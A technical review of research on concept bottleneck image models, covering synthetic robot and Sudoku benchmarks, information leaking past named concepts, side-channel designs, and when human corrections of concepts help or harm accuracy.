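The main task is to sort cartoon robots into two made-up types, Glorps and Drents. The robots differ in nine body parts, and their feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. A robot's type depends on its score. It gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 points for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows. A robot scoring above 16.5 is almost certainly a Glorp, and one scoring below that is almost certainly a Drent, but 11% of labels are wrong for robots within half a point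 of the line. For example, a robot with only a round head, a round body and a closed mouth scores 18 and is a Glorp. Adding knees would lower its score to 15 and make it a Drent.

The models receive 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and at that size their concept detectors do no better than chance at detecting knees.

Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on five concept lists:

- The oracle list has seven concepts from the rule, including "pointy feet". It leaves out elbows.
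- The discovered list has the concepts that annotators might write down after seeing a limited sample. The training pictures show only six of the ten foot shapes, so this list has one concept for each of those six and none for "pointy".
- The machine-labelled list has the same twelve concepts, but the labels come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase.
- A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a fourth list.
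- CLIP picked single words for the last one.

They also compared three sources of correction. The first always supplies the true value. The second is a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept. The third is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that answers from a sharper picture of the robot. They applied corrections only to robots whose predicted type had a reasonable chance of changing as a result.

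The standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) in these tests uses independent training, so its final stage learns from true concept values. This is its accuracy on each list, before any correction and after correction of every concept on the selected robots:

| Concept list | No correction | True values | Expert, 80% right | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
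| Discovered | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| CLIP words | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

On the last three lists, the CBM is a variant designed to work without human labels. An ordinary black-box network reaches 88%. A bottleneck model with the right concepts and perfect corrections beats it by about four points, and no other entry in the table does.

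Even the oracle list is slightly incomplete, because it omits elbows, which affect the label. Robots that match on all seven listed concepts can therefore be of different types. We calculate from the scoring rule that this limits accuracy to about 93%, and the corrected model comes close to that limit.

The problem with the discovered list is its foot concepts. Four in ten test robots have a foot shape that was absent from training. All six foot concepts are correctly marked false for these robots, but that doesn't show whether their feet are pointy. With every concept corrected, the model was right for 77% of these robots and 92% of the others, compared with 91% and 93% on the oracle list. A more careful expert would not have helped, because experts can only correct concepts that are on the list.

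### Three paths around the missing concept

Several newer architectures include a side channel, partly to cope with incomplete lists. In principle they could recover the missing foot shape. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three of them, again with true values as corrections:

| Model | Oracle list, before and after correction | Discovered list, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% |
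| CEM | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% |

None of them beat the black-box network on the discovered list, though the extra path did help somewhat. Before correction, CEM and ProbCBM were more than eight points ahead of the standard model, and CEM stayed ahead after correction. But they did not make up the whole loss, and each fell short for a different reason.

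*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduces the concept embedding model, or **CEM**. For each concept, CEM computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes on a blend weighted by the concept's predicted probability. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1 and a user corrects it to 1, the "present" vector replaces a blend that was nine-tenths "absent". Both vectors still depend on the image, so they can carry details that no listed concept covers.

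Skirzyński and colleagues trained probes on the vectors of four CEMs and found that the vectors did carry the foot shape. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy from flat with at least 99% accuracy. But a probe trained on familiar feet and tested on unfamiliar ones scored 90%, 58%, 48% and 30% on the four models. The vectors apparently represent "pointy" differently when the foot is unfamiliar, and the final stage learned to use only the familiar version. The model where the probe scored 90% was itself 83% accurate on unfamiliar feet, compared with 71% to 74% for the others.

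The same weakness appears on photographs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested models on clean images and on images with speckled noise. Once every concept was set to its true value, a standard bottleneck model did equally well on both, because its answer depended only on the corrected values. A CEM did much worse on the noisy images because its image-dependent vectors remained abnormal after the correction, an effect the paper calls leakage poisoning. The paper's remedy, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus an image-dependent part that shrinks as the model becomes less certain of the concept. This reduces the harm from misleading details by discarding them, so I would not expect it to recover the shape of an unfamiliar foot, though nobody seems to have tried it on the robots.

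**ProbCBM** treats each concept as a probability distribution instead of a single value. A correction replaces the image-based representation with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent", and training fits those two vectors to the concept detector. If the detector can't recognise a concept, the two vectors end up nearly identical. A user who corrects "knees" therefore replaces the information from the image with a vector that carries almost no information about knees. On the discovered list, correcting up to three concepts lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 83.3%.

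A second labelling rule shows this more clearly. Under it, 87.5% of robots are Glorps, and a Drent is any robot with an open mouth, flat feet and knees. The detectors do no better than chance on two of these three concepts. With the oracle list, ProbCBM called every robot a Glorp, even after one concept was perfectly corrected. In a medical setting, this would be like missing every patient with a rare disease. The standard model rose from 83.9% to 95.2% after the same single correction, because its final stage had been trained on true concept values and could use the corrected one.

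**ECBM** is an energy-based model. *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a single network that scores how well an image fits a label, how well the image fits the concepts, and how well the concepts fit the label. In the robot tests, ECBM predicts from the image until somebody intervenes and from the concepts afterwards. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it on the discovered list with the concept terms switched off, its accuracy without intervention rose by 8 points on average, on both familiar and unfamiliar feet. They conclude that learning incomplete concepts damaged the shared encoding of the image.

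The retraining shows that the concept terms caused the loss. I am less sure that the concept list's incompleteness is the reason, because ECBM scored 83.8% before correction when CLIP labelled the same twelve concepts.

ECBM also shows that the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues can be low even when a model's answer bypasses its concepts. ECBM had the lowest task leakage of the four models on the discovered list, at 0.002 against 0.05 for the standard model and 0.11 for ProbCBM, but only because its uncorrected answer does not go through its concepts.

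### Correcting a model with its own answers

The strangest robot result came with machine-made labels, where giving the model the true value of every concept lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the corrections on the same robots but used the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. If the model gave "round head" a probability of 0.7, for example, they entered yes. This never changes whether a concept is right or wrong, so a model that used only the yes-or-no values should give the same answer as before.

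On the robots selected for correction, the machine-labelled model lost 11.3 points when it received its own answers and 14.7 when it received the correct ones. The loss was 7.8 points either way for the list that a language model wrote, and 5.2 either way for the CLIP words. So most or all of the damage comes from replacing the score, whether or not the replacement is correct. The final stage had been relying on leaked information in the exact scores, and any intervention removes that information.

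The standard model lost nothing in this test on the oracle and discovered lists. CEM and ProbCBM lost 15 to 18 points on those lists when given their own answers, so they leak there too. True values still helped them more than their own answers did, because they had learned from accurate labels.

Part of the drop may have another cause. In the machine-labelled model, a correction sets the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training scores. Setting twelve scores to extremes at once may give the final stage a combination that was absent from its training data, and it could then fail even if the leaked information had been unimportant. The test does not separate these explanations. ECBM's drop of 44.5 points is a different case, because any intervention switches that model from the image to its concepts. Whatever the cause, these models work poorly for a user who wants to correct them.

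The test requires only task labels, not true concept labels, so developers could run it on almost any concept model before releasing it to users.

Cartoon robots may be an unusually hard case for CLIP. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which introduced the machine-labelled design, notes that the method works best in domains where CLIP performs best, and recommends human labels for specialised data such as medical images.

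### Two correctors who are both right 80% of the time

The simulated expert and the language model each answer about 80% of concept questions correctly on the oracle and discovered lists, but the expert is more useful. With the expert, the standard model recovered 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have brought, compared with 11% with the language model.

The difference comes from where the errors fall. The expert is right 80% of the time on every concept, including knees. The language model is right only 50% of the time on knees, which the detectors can't see and which most often need correcting. Skirzyński and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the two correctors' answers on knees alone. With one correction allowed per robot on the oracle list, the swap lowered accuracy with the expert from 88.6% to 84.0% and raised accuracy with the language model from 83.9% to 88.5%. Swapping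 the answers on any other concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

Flash-Lite is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger one might well detect the knees. Even so, a corrector's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its value if it fails on the same concepts as the model.

Extra corrections can also lower accuracy. On the oracle list, the expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6% by correcting one concept per robot, but accuracy was only 86.0% when the same expert reviewed every concept. The detectors are already good at most concepts, so an expert who is wrong one time in five will replace many correct predictions with wrong ones.

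### A plausible constraint with the wrong sign

People who know a domain often restrict how a concept may affect the answer. A doctor might insist that a symptom can never lower the predicted risk of a disease. Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a similar restriction by requiring the weight on knees in the final stage to be zero or higher. Knees count towards "Drent" in the true rule, so the correct weight is negative, and training set the weight to zero, the closest value allowed.

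A sensible person could have made this mistake. Glorps and Drents both have knees, and the detector can't recognise them anyway. The usual check would not have caught the mistake, because training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. Before any correction, the constrained model was the more accurate of the two.

The constrained model's disadvantage appeared when someone corrected the concepts. Correcting all of them raised the unconstrained model's score by about 8 points and the constrained model's by 1 or 2, which left the unconstrained model ahead. The constrained model gives knees a weight of zero, so its prediction doesn't change when an expert supplies the true value.

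The scoring rule lets us check these figures by hand. For about 69% of robots, the other features determine the type regardless of knees. The remaining 31% are close cases, with either flat feet and three of the five 6-point features or pointy feet and two of them. The unconstrained model uses knees to decide these cases. If its knee detector is no better than chance, it gets half of them wrong, and its overall accuracy is 84%, which matches the measured 84.5%. A model that ignores knees and picks the more common type gets 72% of the close cases right, or about 91% overall. The unconstrained model can reach 93% when given the true knee values.

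Whether the false constraint was a bad idea depends on who will correct the model. The constraint lowers accuracy by a point or two if somebody reliably supplies correct information about knees, and raises it by several points if nobody does. With the imperfect expert's help, the unconstrained model reaches 88.6% at best, which is probably no better than the constrained model manages with no help. I think the case is still a fair warning, because people choose a concept model in order to correct it, and the version that can't use the most important correction would have scored higher on an accuracy test before deployment.

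### Checking Sudoku boards

In the second benchmark, the structure fits the task. A completed Sudoku board is valid if and only if every row, column and block contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. These 27 conditions serve as the concepts. The models judge whether boards are valid from pictures with printed and handwritten digits, and half of the boards are invalid.

The aim here is to save human work. As in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024), a model may decline to answer when it is unsure, and a person can then verify a few concepts instead of the whole board. Each model must be right on 99% of the boards it decides. Its coverage is the share of boards it decides, and the work saved is the coverage minus the average share of the 27 conditions that a person has to check.

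With legible digits and no human help, the standard concept model decided 79.8% of the boards and the black-box network decided 2.6%. The other concept models decided between 53% and 80%. Skirzyński and colleagues think the concept models probably decided more boards because they learn to detect each condition and learn to combine the conditions as separate tasks.

That may be right, but the concept models also had 27 extra labels for each of 600 training boards, and their network pools its information by row, column and block. The black box is a general image network that has to learn which cells belong together. The gap therefore measures the combined value of correct structure in the labels and the network design when there is little training data. It doesn't show how a black box would do with far more boards.

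Small detection errors add up over 27 conditions. Blurring the digits lowered accuracy on individual concepts from 97.5% to 92.3% and raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25% to 59%. The standard model's coverage dropped to 58.8%.

More human checking did not always save more work. The standard model saved 81.9% of the work on legible boards when people verified up to three concepts per undecided board, but 74.5% when there was no limit, because people spent effort on boards that the model still could not decide. Even with all 27 concepts set to their true values, 42% of its undecided boards stayed undecided.

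The standard model's concepts were right, but its final stage learned the wrong way to combine them. That stage learns a weighted sum of the concepts, in which 25 satisfied conditions can outweigh two violated ones. It gave invalid boards with two violations an 89% probability of being valid. CEM's final stage was more accurate on such boards, and only 12% of its undecided boards stayed undecided.

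Engineers who know the rule can write it into the model by hand. In a separate test, Skirzyński and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the training labels for validity. A model with the rule built in was unaffected, while one that had to learn its final stage lost about 5 points and the black box lost about 20. But the hand-written rule rejects a valid board after a false alarm about just one row. Wrong concepts made 10% of the legible boards and 28% of the blurred ones look invalid when they were valid.

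### From invented tasks to real ones

Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmarks for diagnosing models, not ranking them. They expect a finding to carry over to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it. For example, the Sudoku result should apply to checking forms, where an application is complete only if every required section is complete.

These experiments seem to identify the causes correctly, but a hospital's model may well lose a different number of points, because the size of the loss depends on the designers' choices. They decided that 40% of test robots would have an unfamiliar foot, and a different share would have changed the loss. They also made the robot rule a weighted sum, which the standard model's final stage can learn. Their expert makes errors at random, whereas real radiologists probably find the same images difficult. Other researchers flip concept labels at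 random on real images, so they know the error but not the true rule.

One of the robot findings has had a limited test on real data. On skin images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, perfect corrections raised a bottleneck model from 69.0% to 83.8%. A model that used machine-made labels started at 69.7%, fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections, and recovered to 68.8% once every concept had its true value.

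The contrast was greater on photographs of 25 bird species, though this was a single training run. Before any corrections, the machine-labelled model scored 84.8% and the model trained on raw human annotations scored 39.6%. Up to ten corrections per image hardly changed the machine-labelled model's score. Setting all 312 attributes to their annotated values lowered it to 44.5% and raised the human-labelled model's score to 70.6%.

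## Image experiments on information leaking past the named concepts

The machine-labelled bird model lost nearly half its accuracy when it received the correct attributes, so it was probably using something in its scores besides the attributes. Two groups of researchers showed in 2021 that this can also happen with human labels. They used tasks in which the true concepts gave little or no information about the answer, so any performance beyond what those concepts allowed had to come from other information.

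### A bottleneck with one concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, went back to grading arthritis from knee X-rays by way of ten clinical concepts, and trained models whose bottleneck held only one of the ten. A single feature such as a bone spur reveals only so much about severity. To find out how much, they had a separate predictor grade the knees from the true value of that feature alone. These are the root mean square errors:

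| Source of the grade | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Removing nine of the ten concepts hardly affected the joint model. When the only concept left was one of the least informative, predicting the grade from its true value gave an error of 0.80, while predicting it from the joint model's value gave 0.44. The joint model's value evidently contained much of the information about the grade, even though it was labeled as a single symptom.

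On bird images, Margeloiu and colleagues compared how much each concept affected a model's answers with how much it affected those of a predictor trained on true concepts. The agreement (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for sequential training and 0.24 for joint training. They concluded that independent training might be the only one of the three methods that works as claimed.

Some information about the grade may leak even under sequential training, which should be fairly safe because the encoder is trained before the predictor, so training doesn't reward it for storing that information. For all ten concepts, predicting the grade from the sequential model's value for that concept alone gave an error no higher than using the true value, and up to 0.09 lower. Margeloiu and colleagues described the two sets of errors as similar.

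### Scores for digits that are not there

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this by training models to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always "no" and the concept labels carried no information. A predictor that used the true concepts could only guess, and would be right half the time. They trained the concept detectors and froze them. A predictor they then trained on the detectors' scores was right 69% of the time.

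The leak happens because a detector's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so the score varies from image to image even when the answer is always "no". Here the "is 4" scores followed the main direction in which the images differ from one another (a correlation of −0.72), and position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined meaningless concepts using random boundaries. These leaked in the same way, and leaked more as their number grew. A continuous score picks up some of the layout of the data whether or not training rewards it, which may explain why Almudévar and colleagues found bottleneck units holding information that was useless for the task.

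Rounding the scores removes most of this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes tasks with deliberately uninformative concept labels. Models that used continuous scores were still highly accurate, and rounding reduced their accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative labels. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding doesn't remove all leakage, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about simple images. Ten such concepts can in principle sort images into 1,024 groups.

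In another of their experiments, three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the answer, but the model had labels for only two. The answer was "yes" if at least two of the three were true. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where 0.5 is guessing. Perfect knowledge of the two labeled concepts allows an AUC of at most 0.875. A jointly trained model with only one unit for each labeled concept reached 0.999, and each unit had become a fair predictor of the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75.

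Mahinpei and colleagues tried to prevent this leakage by giving the model a spare, unlabelled unit for whatever the list of concepts omits. The unit did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and in some runs it held information about the two listed concepts instead. They also tried concept whitening, which makes the concept representations uncorrelated. They could still predict any concept from any of the representations, because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other in other ways.

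### Where the detectors look

A score can also be misleading because it comes from the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for concepts that their bird models had predicted correctly. With both independent and joint training, the map for wing pattern covered the entire bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the bird's eye contributed to the predictions of many concepts, and that a model could predict bill length when the bill was not visible. Raman and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), likewise found that concept representations may depend on parts of the image outside the concept's location.

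The labels are a likely cause. The usual bird labels are the same for every member of a species, so any mark that identifies the species also predicts the colour of its wings and legs. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) used chest X-rays to compare labels that describe each image with labels shared by a whole class. With image-level labels, different concepts relied on different parts of the image, although some of those parts lay outside the regions marked as relevant. With class-level labels, the maps of which parts each concept relied on were nearly the same for all the concepts.

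This fault is separate from leakage, because a detector that infers black wings from the eye may output the correct label and no extra information. But a user who reads "black wings" will assume that the model based that label on the wings, and the inference will fail for a bird with unusual plumage. The evidence for this fault is weaker than the evidence for leakage, because saliency maps are unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods are poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

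### Do leakage scores predict what happens when people intervene?

Parisini and colleagues compute their task and inter-concept leakage scores by estimating information from the distances between neighbouring data points and averaging over all concepts. To check that the scores matter in practice, they compared them with a drop in accuracy. This drop is the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model under test with every concept corrected.

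Ordinary accuracy can show no sign of this drop. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, changing only *λ*, the weight on the concept loss. Both models predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When they were given the true concepts, one lost no accuracy and the other fell 67 points short of the reference, and the leakage scores also distinguished the two.

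Across eight datasets, this drop had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with task leakage and 0.41 to 0.86 with inter-concept leakage. The two correlations were 0.72 and 0.67 on birds, and 0.49 and 0.41 on photographs of skin lesions. The task leakage score did better than an older measure, the oracle impurity score, on all eight datasets, and the inter-concept score did better on five.

These correlations are useful but not tight. A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation between models, and 0.49 for about a quarter. The models in each comparison differed mainly in *λ* and in the format of their scores. A low *λ* both increases leakage and makes interventions work badly, so part of the correlation may reflect that setting. A hospital choosing between two quite different designs should probably run the interventions as well.

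### Why models leak

Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage, including weak training on the concepts and the format of the scores. Raising *λ* strengthens the training and helps up to a point. Many models pass on logits, which can take any value, instead of probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Logits leaked more than probabilities even at the best setting of *λ*. A yes-or-no concept needs very little of a score's capacity, and models tend to use the rest to carry other information.

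Incomplete concept sets increased leakage most consistently. Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from five datasets and trained models at three levels of *λ*, and leakage rose in 14 of the 15 cases. More concept training generally did not prevent it.

The fourth cause of leakage is a final predictor of the wrong form. Designers often make the final stage a weighted sum because people can read the weights. If the true rule is more complicated, the encoder can compensate by distorting the concept scores so that a weighted sum gives the right answer. On a version of the coloured solids with a more complicated rule, a weighted sum of the true concepts could reach only about 86% accuracy. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 such cases. With the robots and Sudoku boards, a badly chosen final stage lowered accuracy because it learned from true concept values, which could not be distorted to suit it. Here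 the damage is hidden, because accuracy holds up while the concepts lose their meaning.

They recommend that, before any of this training, designers fit several predictors, from simple to complex, to the true concepts. If none does well, the list of concepts is incomplete, and if nobody can add to it, the task is not suited to a concept-based model.

### The case for leaving a channel open

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that this advice would rule out most real tasks. He proposes to let the missing information through in a way that leaves the named concepts usable. Imagine dividing a model's internal representation into a part that an intervention overwrites and a residual, *r*, that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign, in his terms, when two conditions hold:

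- **Sufficiency**: *I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)*. Once the true concepts *c* are known, the residual says as much about the answer *y* as the whole image *x* does. Nothing useful is lost.
- **Localisation**: the part that an intervention on a concept overwrites carries about as much information about the answer, given everything else in the representation, as the true concept carries given the other true concepts. What the model knows about wing colour is in the place where a user would correct it.

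He encourages sufficiency with an intervention loss, which is the ordinary task loss computed after every concept is set to its true value. The lowest value this loss can reach is the uncertainty left about *y* once *c* and *r* are known, which equals *H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)*. The first term depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second, which is what sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that interventions overwrite only the concepts and that the predictor is flexible enough.

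Localisation is harder to train for directly. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that it arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If true concept values repeatedly appear in the same places during training, it is simpler for the predictor to use them there than for the encoder to store the same information again.

His main experiment keeps 22 of the 112 bird attributes and uses two models. One is a strict bottleneck with independent training. The other adds a side channel of 500 unlabelled units and is trained with the intervention loss.

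| | Strict bottleneck | With side channel |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC of the concept predictions | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Top-five weights shared with a strict bottleneck | 4.45 of 5 | 4.31 of 5 |

The last row shows how many of the five most heavily weighted units for each species are the same in both models. Two strict bottlenecks with different random starting points shared 4.45, so 4.31 is about as high as one could expect. Without the intervention loss, the side-channel model shared only 2.01, and correcting its concepts did not improve its answers. With the loss, corrections helped, and after several corrections the side-channel model was more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected.

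Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who calls the strict model interpretable shouldn't also call the other one interpretable. Both explain their answers only partly, because the list of concepts is incomplete, and the other model is right far more often. This is a persuasive argument about which model to use. Any hospital choosing between 48% and 73% accuracy will want the more accurate model, provided that corrections work.

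The comparison of weights is less convincing evidence of how the model reaches its answers. The side channel is the main difference between the two models, so most of the extra 26 points presumably come through it. A user who reads the top five concepts sees the part of the computation that the two models share. Five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. The unlabelled units also have no fixed range, so a unit with a small weight can have a large effect if it has large activations.

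The gap may also overstate how much the missing concepts reduce accuracy. Parisini and colleagues used what appears to be the same 22-concept version of the data and found that a predictor given the *true* values of the concepts identified 83.6% of the birds. If so, the missing concepts account for only a modest part of the strict model's errors, and much of the rest must come from mistakes in predicting the 22 concepts it has. The side channel would then be compensating for those mistakes as well as for the missing concepts.

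Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the method works best in models where the extra information survives an intervention. On an animal dataset with only 9 of 85 attributes, a joint model with leaked information in its concept scores started out more accurate than the strict bottleneck, but lost accuracy as users corrected it.

### Correct values that make the answer worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, replied within the year in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026). They prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to satisfying both conditions and still do unlimited harm when a user corrects it.

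Their construction is small enough to follow by hand. Let the answer be *y = c + 10u*, where *c* is a listed concept, *u* is an omitted one, and each is an independent coin toss. The detector for *c* is wrong 1% of the time. The side channel does not carry *u* itself. It carries a code, which is 1 when *u* differs from the *predicted* value of *c* and 0 when they agree, and the predictor recovers *u* by combining the code with the concept. Suppose that *c* is really 1 and *u* is 0, so that the right answer is 1, but the detector outputs 0 for *c*:

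| | Value of *c* in use | Code in the side channel | Recovered *u* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |

The correction increases the error in the answer from 1 to 10. The user fixed a real mistake, but the code in the side channel had been computed from the mistaken value and didn't match the corrected one. Averaged over all cases, the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly in this model, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1. With a rarer detector error and a larger number in place of 10, the shortfall shrinks towards zero and the harm grows without limit.

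The theorem is correct, but it refutes less than it may seem to. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the representation can guarantee useful interventions, because their usefulness also depends on the predictor. The intervention loss would also penalise this model heavily. A side channel that simply carried *u* would give perfect answers after every correction, so minimising the loss would strongly favour it.

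Partial correction is a more serious problem. The intervention loss measures a model's error only after a user has corrected every concept. A radiologist with fifty concepts to review will check three or four, and the training doesn't cover the resulting mix of true and predicted values.

To cover it, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss. During training they correct a random set of concepts, then correct one more, and compare the task loss before and after the extra correction. If the loss rises, the penalty equals the increase; otherwise it is zero. The penalty can change the side channel and the predictor but not the concept predictions, so training cannot reduce it by changing how the model predicts the concepts.

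They first tried this on generated data with five listed concepts, where they could check all 120 orders of correction. Without either loss, 84% of the orders passed through a state that was worse than no correction. This happened more often when the answer depended more on unlisted concepts.

The experiment on images of real birds used 80 different lists of 50 attributes, three models trained on each list, and 512 random orders for correcting the attributes. Compared with making no corrections, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average task loss by 0.0198 in models trained with neither the intervention loss nor the monotonic loss, and lowered it by 0.0019 in models trained with the intervention loss. But even with the intervention loss, 91.2% of the orders raised the task loss above its uncorrected level at some point, and the worst point in an order raised it by 0.0054 on average.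 Adding the monotonic loss reduced these figures to 51.4% and 0.0004. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout. The intervention loss increased the mean squared error of the concept predictions by about 10%, and adding the monotonic loss reversed roughly two-thirds of that increase.

So the remedy made the harm much smaller, but about half of the orders still had some. Both percentages overstate the problem, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than a hundred-millionth at any point along it. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability that the model gives to the correct species by only about half a percent of its value. However, these are averages over more than two thousand photographs. A correction that helps most images slightly could still ruin the answer for a few, and the average would not reveal those cases, which would matter most in medicine.

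Verghese and colleagues think the harm arises because a correction changes the concepts but not the side channel, so the predictor receives a combination that did not occur in training. They add that this can also happen with a complete concept list, as in the example of black wings that are supposedly not dark.

### Training a model not to leak

Other researchers still want to remove this leakage. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) built f-CBM, a model that classifies images together with text, and added an estimate of Parisini and colleagues' task leakage score to its training loss. They also replaced the weighted sum in the final stage with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer, which learns a curve for each pair of concept and class. People can still inspect the curves, and because the layer is more flexible than a weighted sum,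 the encoder is less likely to distort the concepts.

On news articles with photographs, divided into four categories, the leakage loss cut average task leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 98.0%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, although the loss does not target it. Early in training, scores for the concept "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, though it should be equally irrelevant to all three. By the end of training, the scores for the three groups almost completely overlapped.

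Accuracy was easy to keep on this task, where an ordinary network got 98.5% and the model had 195 concepts for telling four categories apart. On images of 15 bird species, f-CBM fell well short of an ordinary network, identifying 79.3% against 91.3%, even though both also received a written description that Moreau and colleagues had generated from each bird's attributes. A strict bottleneck with independent training identified 66.2% and leaked slightly more than f-CBM (0.032 against 0.026). With a larger underlying network, f-CBM improved to 85.3% but leaked more than the strict bottleneck (0.045 against 0.025).

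For the news data, a language model wrote the concepts, and the "true" concept values are other models' scores of how well each article and picture matched them. A leakage score near zero therefore means that f-CBM's concepts reveal little more about the answer than those scores do, and the scores may themselves contain more information than the concepts' names suggest. Moreau and colleagues also trained f-CBM to lower the same leakage score they used to judge it, and that score misses leaks spread across several concepts. Their intervention test is better evidence because the training did not directly target it. On the news data, f-CBM was the only one of four designs that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts.

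### What a successful intervention establishes

Almost everyone in this dispute relies on intervention accuracy, the model's accuracy after someone corrects its concepts. Parisini and colleagues hold that in an ordinary bottleneck a poor result always means leakage, though a good result doesn't rule it out. The first claim is a little too strong when people correct only some of the concepts, because a model with no leakage can still lose accuracy if a correction produces a combination of concepts that no real bird has.

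A concept embedding model has two vectors for each concept, and a correct intervention selects the one that matches the truth. Designers usually insert random correct interventions during training. Parisini and colleagues point out that this rewards the model for putting more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other one. They found signs of this on the bird data and on one generated dataset, but not on three others. Where it happens, correcting "black wings" improves the answer partly because it selects the vector with more information about the answer, and the predictor may have learned little about black wings.

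One of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments goes further, though he presents it as support for the intervention loss. He took an ordinary network, picked 22 neurons, and trained it with the intervention loss but with no loss for predicting concepts. Supplying true concept values to those neurons then improved the network's answers. Without intervention, however, the neurons predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 81%, compared with about 94% in the concept models. The network had learned to use true values when someone supplied them, but this is weak evidence about what the neurons represent when nobody intervenes, which is how the network runs nearly all the time.

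Intervention accuracy is therefore a good measure of whether people can correct a model, which is all some users need, but a poor measure of faithfulness. It tests how the predictor responds to values from outside, while an explanation has to describe the values the model produced itself. Entering the model's own rounded answers, as in the robot experiments, reveals information hidden in the exact scores. It would not expose a separate side channel, because corrections don't change that channel. To test for one, researchers could take two X-rays with identical concept values and swap only their side-channel activations. If the grades change, they depend on something that is not in the concept list.

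## Experiments with wrong, noisy or borrowed concept labels

Researchers measure leakage by comparing a model's concepts with their true values, which in practice are the labels that annotators wrote down. Anyone who labels 112 attributes on thousands of bird photographs will make mistakes. Many developers have no concept labels for their task, so they borrow them from another dataset or have a vision-language model generate them. Some of the resulting errors ruin a model's accuracy, which its developers will notice, but others leave the accuracy intact while the concepts no longer match their names.

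### Flipping labels at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models on concept labels after flipping each label with a fixed probability. They used the bird photographs and Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 yes-or-no attributes. Their main models used independent training, so the encoder and the final stage both learned from the flipped labels. In some runs they also gave images the wrong species, but wrong concepts alone did nearly as much harm as the two together.

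Flipping 10% of the concept labels lowered accuracy on birds by 16.6 percentage points. Flipping 40% lowered it from 74.3% to 4.0%, although the model still got 85.4% of the concepts right, down from 96.5%.

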